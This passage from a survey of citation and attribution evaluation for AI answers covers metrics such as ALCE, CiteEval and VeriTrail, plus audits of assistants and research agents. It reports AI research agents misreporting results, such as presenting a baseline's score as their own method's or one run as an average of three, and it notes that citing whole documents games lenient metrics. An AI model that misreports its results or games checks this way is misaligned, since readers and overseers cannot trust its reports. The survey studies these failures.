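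Precision is the weaker score mainly because TRUE gives only yes-or-no answers, so it cannot detect partial support. The raters accepted a citation that supported any part of a sentence, as long as the sentence's citations together fully supported it. They agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's judgments that a citation was irrelevant.

Suppose, for example, that the second sentence of the lighthouse answer also cites F, another page that names Thomas Hale as the designer. F does not support the whole sentence, and B and C are enough without it, so F counts as irrelevant. B now counts as irrelevant too, because C and F are enough without B. Adding one accurate citation has lowered the precision of the whole answer from 4/5 to 3/6. Removing both B and F would leave Hale's role as the designer without a source.

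Gao and colleagues did not intend to penalize extra sources in general. They note that people often cite more than the minimum to add credibility, and that readers may welcome this for claims such as medical advice. Under their formula, two passages that each support the entire sentence both pass. The problem arises when each passage supports only part of the sentence. Gao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, but in 2023 it did so poorly.

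### Partial credit

A year later, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, gave that job to GPT-4o. Their benchmark, LongBench-Cite, contains 1,000 tasks in English and Chinese. The model reads one or more long documents in full and cites numbered sentences from them, so there is no separate search step. GPT-4o then scores the citations under three changed rules:

- Recall is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
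- A citation gets a precision of 1 if it supports any key point of the statement, even if the statement as a whole lacks full support.
- A sentence without citations gets a recall of 1 if it only introduces, connects, summarises or reasons from other parts of the answer.

With passage F included, the lighthouse answer would have a precision of 5/6 under these rules, because only the passage about the lamp fails. If the second sentence cited B alone, it would get half credit for recall and full credit for precision, whereas ALCE would give it no credit for either.

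More generous rules are also easier to exploit. A model could cite an entire document after every sentence and score high on both recall and precision. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the average length of the cited text, and *SelfCite* (2025) tracks length on the same benchmark. GPT-4o, tested as a writer, had a citation F1 of 65.6, with citations averaging 220 tokens, or about six sentences. LongCite-8B, a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained for the task, scored 72.0 with citations averaging 85 tokens, so someone checking its answers would have much less to read.

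Zhang and colleagues also had people label 909 citations. GPT-4o's precision judgements matched the human labels 88.8% of the time, while ALCE's matched only 47.4% of the time, far below the 77.6% in the original ALCE study. But the labels followed LongBench-Cite's rules, so some of ALCE's disagreements with them are cases where it correctly applied a stricter definition.

### Claims within a sentence

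Partial credit shows that part of a sentence lacks support, but not which part. *ALiiCE* (2024) addresses this for sentences with citations in more than one place, such as "Cups can be made of glass (A) or plastic (B, C)". A program uses the sentence's grammar to split it into "Cups can be made of glass", with A as its source, and "Cups can be made of plastic", with B and C. ALiiCE then applies ALCE's recall and precision tests to each claim.

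ALiiCE corrects an error in which ALCE treats a good citation as redundant. In one of the paper's examples, one passage supports both claims in a sentence and another supports only the second claim. ALCE checks the claims together, so it marks the second passage as irrelevant because the first is enough to support the whole sentence. ALiiCE checks the second passage against the claim it follows and accepts the citation.

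Splitting also makes recall stricter, because a source attached to the plastic claim can no longer make up for a missing source on glass. It can make recall more lenient too, because a good claim no longer loses credit when the claim beside it is bad. In tests, the stricter effect was larger. For GPT-3.5's ASQA answers with citations inside sentences, recall was 80.4 under ALCE and 75.4 under ALiiCE, while precision rose from 67.2 to 74.2. Agreement with human raters on ASQA was good, with a kappa of 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision.

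The grammatical analysis sometimes produces nonsense, such as "signs of fetal death include gas Deuel's halo sign". These errors rarely affect the NLI model's output, which changed for 5 of 1,935 claims from ASQA and 32 of 3,923 from ELI5 when GPT-3.5 cleaned up the extracted claims.

A bigger limitation is that ALiiCE separates claims only where the writer has placed separate citations. If all the citations come at the end of a sentence, ALiiCE treats the sentence as one unit, however many claims it makes. Most models put citations at the end. In one test of GPT-3.5 on ELI5, only 8% of answers had citations inside sentences.

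### Which sentences need a source

ALCE evaluates only the passages an answer cites. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that this misses better sources that the system retrieved but did not cite. In their example, an answer about inertia cites the script of a science fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so ALCE would give it a full score, but a physics book would be a more credible source.

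CiteEval rates each statement's citations from 1 to 5 against everything the system retrieved. Human annotators first decide where the statement came from, then note which citations they would delete or add, and then give a rating. An automatic version uses GPT-4o to follow similar steps.

The first step changes the scores considerably. In 1,200 answers from four models, the annotators traced 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to reasoning or other material within the answer, 3.1% to parametric memory and 0.6% to the user's question. CiteEval leaves out everything except the first group. The same sentence can therefore receive quite different treatment:

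| Case | ALCE | LongBench-Cite | CiteEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening sentence that repeats the question, without a citation | Recall 0 | Recall 1 | Left out |
| A fact from parametric memory, without a citation | Recall 0 | Recall 0 | Left out |
| A fact from a retrieved passage, without a citation | Recall 0 | Recall 0 | Penalised |
| A sentence whose cited passages support only part of it | Recall 0 | Recall 0.5 | A rating from 1 to 5 |

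Excluding a harmless opening sentence from the score is better than penalizing it, as ALCE does, or giving it full marks, as LongBench-Cite does. Xu and colleagues suggest that giving full marks inflates the scores of long answers with many such sentences. In their evaluation, LongCite-8B scored well below GPT-4o, at 0.559 against 0.898 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had scored higher than GPT-4o on LongBench-Cite. Their evaluation also used different questions and documents from LongBench-Cite, so the scoring rules may explain only part of the reversal.

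CiteEval calculates a second score that ignores every sentence without a citation, because users of commercial search tools often see only the sources an answer cites. LongCite-8B scores 0.846 on it. Its citations are mostly good where they appear, but on average 45% of the statements in its answers have no citation.

The automatic version of CiteEval has a correlation of 0.668 with human ratings of whole answers, compared with 0.219 for ALCE's F1. The gap exists partly because the raters were instructed to apply CiteEval's criteria rather than ALCE's.

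CiteEval's treatment of parametric memory is harder to defend if the aim is accountability. Xu and colleagues reason that a system cannot cite a passage it never received. That is a fair way to judge how the system cites, but the reader still has an unsupported claim. If the shop assistant's promise of free return postage came from the model's memory, CiteEval would leave it out of the score, while ALCE would count it as a failure of recall.

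## Linking evidence through several steps of inference

ALCE and its successors compare a statement with its cited passages in one step. That works when a sentence repeats its source, but many answers need reasoning. For example, a citation for George Harrison's age leads to two dates, and the reader has to subtract one from the other. When several inferences separate the passages from the statement, a single verdict does not show which inference failed. Some researchers therefore have models write out the reasoning behind an answer. Others trace text through pipelines in which one model's output becomes the next input.

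### Entailment trees

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) explains an answer by showing how it follows from known facts. The root of an entailment tree is a hypothesis, the question and its answer rewritten as one statement. The leaves are facts, and every statement in between is an intermediate conclusion that follows from the statements directly beneath it.

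One step in their dataset combines two premises:

- Species that resemble each other may have an ancestor in common.
- Rhinoceroses resemble horses.

Together, the premises entail that rhinoceroses and horses might share a common ancestor, and this conclusion can serve as a premise further up the tree. A step is valid if its conclusion is what "a person would typically infer".

The dataset, EntailmentBank, contains 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions, with 5,881 steps in total and an average of 3.2 per tree. Half of the trees have only one or two steps, and the largest have 17. Three trained students built the trees from a collection of science facts, adding their own facts where the collection had gaps. A tree took about 20 minutes to build, and the whole dataset took about 600 hours.

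Dalvi and colleagues then trained a model with 11 billion parameters to produce trees, and made the task harder in stages.

| Facts given to the model | Trees that matched the reference completely |
|---|---|
| Only the facts in the reference tree | 35.3% |
| The same facts mixed with irrelevant ones | 25.6% |
| 25 facts retrieved from the whole collection | 2.9% |

The automatic scores are too low, because the same facts can often form more than one valid tree. When the researchers judged 50 trees from the easiest setting by hand, they accepted 58%. The drop in the last row has a different cause. The search found only 66.1% of the facts that the trees needed, and a tree with a missing leaf cannot match. Current models reason far better than the ones tested, but they still depend on the search to supply the facts.

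### How Entailer scores a tree

A year later, some of the same researchers built a system that constructs a tree and uses it to choose an answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, start from the possible answers to a question, turn each into a hypothesis and try to prove it:

1. The model proposes premises that might together entail the hypothesis.
2. It scores each premise from 0 to 1 for whether the premise is true. Tafjord and colleagues call this the model's belief, by which they mean only how the model answers when asked if a statement is true.
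3. It scores the step separately, for whether the hypothesis would follow if the premises were true.
4. It treats each premise as a new hypothesis and repeats the process, up to a depth limit.

The scoring is necessary because a model trained to generate premises will generate them for almost any claim. For the claim that a rabbit has six legs, an early version generated the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs.

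Each statement *H* gets a direct score *d*(*H*), for the model's belief in it without any argument. If the model has proposed premises *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the statement also gets a proof score:

*r*(*H*) = *s*(*p*₁) × *s*(*p*₂) × … × *s*(*p*ₙ) × *e*

Here *e* is the score of the step, and *s* is the overall score of a statement, which is the higher of its two scores:

*s*(*H*) = max(*d*(*H*), *r*(*H*))

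One of the paper's examples is the hypothesis that a suit of armor conducts electricity. The model assigned high confidence to two premises, that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity, but not to the hypothesis itself. The paper does not give the scores, so the numbers here are invented. The premises in the second and third rows are also invented.

| Statement | Direct score | Proposed premises and their scores | Step | Proof score | Overall score |
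|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suit of armor conducts electricity | 0.60 | It is made of metal (0.90); metals conduct electricity (0.99) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A suit of armor is made of metal | 0.90 | It is made of steel (0.98); steel is a metal (0.99) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Metals conduct electricity | 0.99 | Metals contain free electrons (0.97); materials with free electrons conduct electricity (0.98) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

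The first proof raises the hypothesis's score from 0.60 to 0.87. The second raises the score of one of the first proof's premises from 0.90 to 0.96, so the system keeps it and recalculates the hypothesis's score as 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.93. The third proof scores lower than the model's direct belief, so the system discards it and "metals conduct electricity" remains a leaf. Since each premise multiplies the score by at most one, a long argument succeeds only if the model is very confident of each part.

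After repeating this for every possible answer, Entailer selects the one with the highest-scoring proof. This made little difference to accuracy in 2022 tests on two sets of science questions. Entailer answered 75.2% and 75.4% correctly, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% when the same model judged the answers directly. Building the proofs took about six minutes per question.

Six annotators also compared Entailer's proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. About 90% of Entailer's premises seemed correct to them. But the comparison covered only correct answers and single-step proofs, so it doesn't show how well people can follow proofs with more steps.

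### What a tree adds, and what it lacks

A reader who disagrees with a tree can find the premise or step they reject. In the rabbit example, the step is valid but the premise about animals is false. Another Entailer proof concluded that cooking food requires a fire, because cooking requires heat and fire can heat things. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because an electric stove also provides heat. A single link from the conclusion to a page about cooking would not show whether the error was in a premise or in the step.

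This also lets users make specific corrections. Tafjord and colleagues imagine a user who asks whether a magnet can attract a penny and receives a proof that relies on copper being magnetic. The user rejects that premise, and the system tries again with the correction in its prompt.

But the tree doesn't have to rest on any document. Entailer can accept outside text, but in these tests it received none and generated every premise itself. It stops expanding a branch when further argument no longer raises the score, whether or not it has reached a fact that a reader could look up. A valid tree can therefore consist entirely of parametric memory, and a high score shows only that the model is confident. If the shop's assistant had high confidence that shops accept returns for 30 days, it could build a convincing proof without opening the Returns Policy.

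EntailmentBank is closer to being traceable, because most of the leaves in its trees come from an identified collection. A tree can trace an answer to documents only if each leaf has its own citation. A test like ALCE's can then check each citation in one step.

Tafjord and colleagues call their proofs "faithful" because the system always selects the answer with the best proof, so the answer depends on the proofs. This is a stronger connection than an explanation written afterwards, but it differs from the faithfulness of a citation because it links the answer to the model's own statements rather than to a source. The connection no longer holds if the system may instead choose a direct answer with higher confidence. In that version, the selected answer did not have the best proof in 16.8% of cases on one question set and 14.2% on the other.

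### Labelling the step instead of writing it out

A simpler approach keeps the direct link to a source and adds a label for the kind of reasoning involved. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to follow each sentence of its answer with the source sentences it relies on and one of three labels from the TROVE taxonomy: quotation, compression or inference. Quotation includes wording very close to the source's, while inference applies to conclusions that the source supports but does not state. An inference label does not show the intermediate reasoning, so the reader still has to reconstruct it.

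The researchers trained GenProve, a model with 8 billion parameters, on answers that GPT-4o had labelled and people had checked. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to improve both the wording of the answers and the links. In the test, a link counts as correct only if its document, sentence and label all match those of a reference link. GenProve's F1 score was 51.2. The best of the 14 other models, GLM-4.5, scored 44.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9. The other models had only instructions, while GenProve had trained on thousands of examples in the same format.

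The scores for each kind of link differ much more:

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise that inference is difficult, and Gemini's score supports this. However, compression was harder than inference for 8 of the 15 models, including GenProve. The clearest difference is between copying a source and using it in any other way. Low scores don't necessarily mean bad evidence, because a model gets no credit for choosing a different sentence that supports the claim equally well, or for labelling a close paraphrase as compression when it is labelled as a quotation in the reference.

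Training a model to produce better links can also make its answers worse. When the researchers removed the reward for matching the reference answer's wording, the link score rose to 60.3, but BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference answer, fell from 42.2 to 24.6.

### Following a claim through a pipeline

In basic RAG, a model writes only once, so comparing the answer with the retrieved passages checks the only step between them. Many current systems write several times. To summarise a novel, for instance, a model may summarise each section, then groups of those summaries, and finally the whole book. An error in an early summary can pass into the later ones built on it, and a citation from the final text to the novel doesn't show which summary introduced the error.

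*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) divides traceability in pipelines that generate intermediate texts into two parts. Provenance is the path from a supported claim back through the intermediate texts to the source. Error localisation identifies the stage where an unsupported claim probably entered.

VeriTrail represents the pipeline as a graph. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow connects each input to the text that a model or program produced from it. The method extracts claims from the final output and checks each one backwards:

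1. It takes the texts that went into the final output, splits them into sentences and numbers the sentences.
2. A language model selects the sentences that bear on the claim, and software discards any number that matches no sentence.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim.
4. If it does, VeriTrail moves to the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. If it does not, VeriTrail checks the inputs of every text from the last round, in case the model overlooked something.
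5. The process ends when it reaches the source, or after a set number of consecutive failures.

Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail* traces a claim that US legislators had tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies. The method found support in an intermediate answer, then in a report, then in a short description of North Carolina's General Assembly, and finally in a news article that quoted someone named Stein on a bill to cap insulin prices in the state. A reader can follow this path to judge whether one state's bill justifies the broader claim, without reading the rest of the graph.

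According to a second claim, slow retail car sales in China were partly due to the difficulty of repairing electric car batteries. The closest intermediate sentence said only that battery problems "may also contribute" to slow sales, and did not mention China. Neither the first nor the second round of checks found full support for the claim, so VeriTrail located the error in the final answer. If an intermediate summary had supported the claim but the text it summarized had not, VeriTrail would have located the error in that summary.

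Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, and on 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. People had labelled the claims as supported or unsupported. Each cell in this table gives the figure for the books first, then the news. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Warnings that were correct |
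|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 84.6% / 83.0% | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three | 83.6% / 76.3% | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% |
| Retrieving source passages for each claim | 76.5% / 74.0% | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the full source | 60.8% / 57.6% | 31.2% / 70.1% | 33.7% / 29.4% |

The stopping rule affects both how many unsupported claims are missed and how many warnings are false alarms. An operator who stops after one failure catches most unsupported claims, but more than half of the warnings about the books are false alarms. Waiting for three failures makes the warnings more reliable but misses nearly half of the unsupported claims about the news.

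The human labels cover only the final claims, so these figures measure how well VeriTrail detects errors, not whether it assigns them to the right stage. The path it returns is also only a possible derivation. The graph establishes that each text was available to the next step, but a model could have written the claim from what it learned in training. The operator also has to save every intermediate text, and one of the pipelines in the test produced over 100,000 of them.

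### Numbers from the wrong experiment

AI research agents write code, run experiments and report the results in papers, so the source of a number is often a file that the agent created. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions had passed the benchmark's check for research integrity.

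The researchers compared 256 numbers from 18 submissions with the agents' files. After they removed settings and extraction errors, 211 numerical claims remained, of which 158 were traceable to the right result. The other 53 were unsupported: 47 appeared in the files only as a value for something else, and 6 did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers were of the first kind.

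One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that value belonged to the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another reported a standard deviation as an error rate. A third gave the result of a single run as the average of three. All of these values appear in the agent's files, so a program that only searches the files for them will report success.

Such a program misses most unsupported claims. It rejected only 13% of them (its specificity) on held-out submissions, which the researchers had set aside until they finished designing their method. Agents write so many numbers to their files that chance matches are common. When the researchers altered reported values slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

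These chance matches also make the 81% figure less certain, because an invented number would usually match some unrelated entry, and annotators could then class it as coming from the wrong source. One of the 47 claims, a multiplier of 1.57, matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Misattribution is a convincing explanation when the match is the same measurement from a neighbouring experiment, but much less convincing when the match is an unrelated quantity like this one.

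Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the file:

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

*C* is the set of words near the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words attached to the value in the file, including the file's name. The numerator counts the words they share. If the paper's context has nine distinct words, the file entry has four, and three are in both, the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.32. The program certifies a number only if it scores at least 0.12 and outscores all ten slightly different values when the search is repeated with them.

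In one paper, the words "half-chain entropy" appeared near 0.8749 and matched an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38, and the program certified the number. In another paper, an encoder's result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11. The program did not certify the result, and the annotators agreed that the source was wrong.

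On the held-out submissions, 27 of the 29 numbers that the program certified were traceable. But it found only about a third of the traceable numbers, and 19 of the 31 it declined to certify were traceable. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number by hand, not evidence that the agent made it up. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same candidate entries as the annotators, recognised far more of the traceable numbers than the program did, but across the whole sample it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted 7.

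The program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8% and 17% in those by the other seven agents. It could check only four of Astra's papers, and all the results come from one benchmark. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them. This is the same remedy as having software copy quotations, and it works only if the agent selects the right entry.

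### Correct answers without evidence

An agent's log can also contain the right documents but not the link between them. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in saved runs of agents that handled tasks at a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account named on it and cited "in-3" as its basis. The log contains the bill, the payment and the citation, but an investigator also needs the table that connects the agent's labels to its records to establish that "in-3" means the bill.

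The researchers gave 64 such cases to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and asked which earlier record the agent had cited as the source of a particular value. Each model saw every case with and without the table. In 28 cases, no answer was justified without the table, and the right response was to say so.

| Model and evidence | Justified refusals | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were correct |
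|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet named a record in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of its answers matched the full log. An ordinary accuracy test would count those 22 as successes, but the model had guessed from context, and an investigator who repeated its finding could not show where it came from. Comparing the two models' answers would not have exposed the problem either, since they gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases.

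The table improved the evidence much more than the accuracy. Sonnet's answers matched the full log in 49 of 64 cases with the table, up from 46 without it. Both models still made mistakes when given the table, while a simple program that looked up the labels made none. Yun and colleagues removed the tables deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often real logs lack them. If an agent's operator never saves the table, a later investigator can find the bill and the payment but cannot prove that the agent cited the bill as its reason for paying.

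## Citing a source and staying within it

The tests described so far each apply to a single statement, step or number. Someone who acts on an answer usually relies on all of it, including any sentences without citations. An output is contained if the sources the system was allowed to use support every claim in it.

### What containment requires

Let the output *A* consist of the claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and let *S* be the permitted sources taken together. As before, φ is 1 if the sources entail the claim and 0 if they don't:

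contained(*A*, *S*) = 1 if φ(*S*, *c*ᵢ) = 1 for every claim *c*ᵢ; otherwise 0

The operator decides which sources are permitted. For the shop's assistant, *S* contained two pages. For a research agent, *S* could contain every page the agent opened, or only pages from approved publishers.

Containment requires every sentence to follow from a permitted page, whether or not the sentence has a citation, whereas citation recall depends on the citations. A single unsupported sentence therefore violates containment, though it barely lowers the recall of a long report.

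Taking the sources together lets an answer combine facts from different pages. But the definition stops working when permitted sources disagree, because no reader can accept both a page that allows returns for 30 days and another that allows 14. In formal logic, a contradiction entails every claim. The practical solution is to report the disagreement by attributing 30 days to one page and 14 to the other, which stays within the sources without hiding the conflict, as giving only one figure would.

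### How a cited answer leaves its sources

In these invented examples, source A is a council notice about a bridge and source B is a newspaper article about local shops.

| Change | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | A: "Mill Bridge closed to vehicles on 3 May." | Mill Bridge closed to vehicles on 3 May after a driver reported cracks (A). |
| Dropped qualification | A: "The bridge should reopen in October if the steel arrives on time." | The bridge should reopen in October (A). |
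| Stronger verb | A: "Inspectors suspect that heavy lorries caused the cracks." | Inspectors found that heavy lorries caused the cracks (A). |
| Joined conclusion | A: the closing date. B: "Shops on Mill Street sold less in May than in April." | The closure has hurt shops on Mill Street (A, B). |
| Uncited sentence between cited ones | Neither source gives the bridge's age. | The bridge closed to vehicles on 3 May (A). It is the oldest in the county. Inspectors suspect that heavy lorries caused the cracks (A). |
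| Contradiction elsewhere | A: "Repairs will cost £2 million." Further down: "Update, 20 June: the estimate is now £3 million." | Repairs will cost £2 million (A). |

The added detail is easy to miss because the rest of the sentence matches the notice. In the sentence about the shops, both citations are relevant, but the claim that the closure caused the fall in sales appears in neither source. A program that examines only cited sentences will skip the claim about the bridge's age, and a reader may assume that the next citation covers it. The error about the cost of the repairs may be the hardest to catch, because a reader who follows the link will find the exact figure and have little reason to keep reading.

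Real answers contain similar errors. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, working with the BBC, gives examples from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested a lack of "preparation". Copilot presented as fact a politician's opinion, given in an interview, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

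### Missing support and contradiction

A yes-or-no test of support gives the same result for a claim that no source mentions and a claim that a source contradicts, but the two need different treatment. No source says the bridge is the oldest in the county, but it may be, so an editor can look for a source or delete the sentence. If the answer had contradicted the notice by putting the closure on 4 May, the editor would need to correct the date or find out whether the notice was wrong.

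Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, compare every sentence of an answer with every sentence of its sources. Each pair gets a label of +1 if the source sentence supports the answer, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it is irrelevant. For the bridge, the labels would be:

| Sentence in the answer | "Repairs will cost £2 million" | "The estimate is now £3 million" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
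| Repairs will cost £2 million. | +1 | −1 | Evidence on both sides |
| Repairs will cost £1 million. | −1 | −1 | Contradicted |
| It is the oldest bridge in the county. | 0 | 0 | No evidence |

A test that looks only for support would pass the £2 million sentence and fail the other two without distinguishing them.

To train and test a program for this task, the researchers labelled 700 answers that people had written from documents. They found 4,565 supporting pairs but only 94 contradicting ones, so annotators wrote another 3,246 contradictions. The resulting model, also called ETRACER, processes the whole answer and all its sources at once. Its F1 score for contradictions was 89.2, compared with 70.0 for a version that classified each pair of sentences separately. For support, the scores were closer, at 75.6 and 72.3. Processing supporting and contradicting sentences together helps because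 they often look alike. ETRACER identified 18 of the 24 naturally occurring contradictions in the test set and the other version identified 1, though 24 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Chu and colleagues also asked 30 people to decide whether sentences in an answer could stand as written. Some sentences had evidence on both sides, so the right decision was to reject them. Participants rejected them 27.9% of the time when they saw only the answer and the document, and 23.4% of the time when they could also highlight the supporting evidence. When they could highlight the contradicting evidence as well, the figure rose to 51.9%. The small drop with supporting highlights could be chance, but there was no sign that they helped. All the highlights came from human labels, so highlights from a program that makes mistakes would probably help less.

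### Why a high average does not protect one answer

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, and the sources support each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is contained is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each sentence in a 20-sentence answer independently has a 0.95 probability of being supported by its source, an average of 19 sentences are supported, but almost two thirds of answers include at least one that isn't. For nine in ten answers to be fully supported, the probability for each sentence would have to be about 0.995. At 0.95, a 100-sentence report would be fully supported less than 1% of the time.

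Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because poor search results for one question can cause several errors in the same answer. With the same 95% average, the share of contained answers could range from zero, if every answer has exactly one bad sentence, to 95%, if one answer in 20 is bad throughout. An audit therefore has to count whole answers as well as sentences.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, did both. They generated 1,200 medical questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic, the physicians' reference site UpToDate and the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, then asked five models to answer them. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and uses GPT-4 to compare every statement with every source in the answer. A statement passes if at least one source supports it, whether or not the answer cites that source for it.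 This is close to containment but stricter in one respect, because a statement that needs two sources together fails. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors in 88% of the cases the doctors checked.

For GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement. In a sample that a doctor checked by hand, answers averaged 4.6 statements. If the answers written with search were about that long and the errors were independent, only about a fifth of them would have had full support. Just over half did, which suggests that the errors clustered. Clustering leaves more answers fully supported at the same error rate, but half is still a poor rate for medical advice. GPT-4 was the only one of the five models with search. Across all five, between about 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support.

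### Audits of assistants and research agents

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit of AI search products, found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in their answers. The products have changed a lot since then, and later audits also cover longer and more complex outputs.

The EBU's study is one of the largest studies of AI assistants that the public uses. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 common questions in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities.

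| Assistant | Significant sourcing problems | Significant problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

These ratings apply to whole answers. The sourcing figure does not measure how often answers went beyond their sources, because it includes answers without links, which may have stayed within a source the reader could not identify. Missing links were a large part of Gemini's problem, since 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. The journalists began each question by asking the assistant to use their organisation's sources where possible. Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it, which it might do less often with ordinary questions.

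The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%, although the rounds used slightly different methods and some different product versions.

Research agents write longer reports, so they have more opportunities to make claims their sources don't support. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. They ran the models in their own agent, so the results don't describe ChatGPT or other finished products. Software extracted each citation and its claim, then downloaded the cited page. A model then judged whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts.

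| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly a quarter of even the best model's citations failed the last test, but someone who spot-checked these reports by clicking a few links and glancing at the pages would be reassured. If the failures were independent, about one in 200 reports with 20 citations would pass completely.

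When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links worked and pages were relevant more than 92% of the time at every setting. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts when they combine more sources. The scoring method may also contribute to the fall, because it compares a claim with each source separately and applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A report that combines more sources could therefore lose marks for sentences that those sources jointly support.

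A low citation score can also mean either that an agent added something that was not in its material or that it stayed within the material but cited it badly. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) separated these faults by comparing each agent's sentences with the input it had received. They call a sentence a hallucination if the input doesn't fully support it. In their other three categories, the input does support the sentence, but the relevant input had no citation, the sentence itself has no citation, or its citations cover only part of the input it uses.

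They applied this test to three open-source research systems, in which some agents search, others write notes and an orchestrator assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports originated with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation faults. Sentences that passed the test may still go beyond the original web pages, because the test assumes that each agent's input is correct, and 70.8% of the sampled sentences from AI-Q's note-writing agents had errors of their own.

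Agents that summarised one document at a time were much more reliable. In the other two systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, 0.9% and 14.9% of these agents' sentences had errors, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's search agent, which summarised several documents together. These figures come from automatic labels on 20 research tasks, and the labels exactly matched human ones for 76% of the 50 sentences that people checked. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. These changes removed two obvious causes of error, but citation recall rose by only 5 percentage points.

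Even these audits check only some of the steps between a claim and a trustworthy source. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found no benchmark that checks the claim, the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source together.

### Quotation, abstention and checks before release

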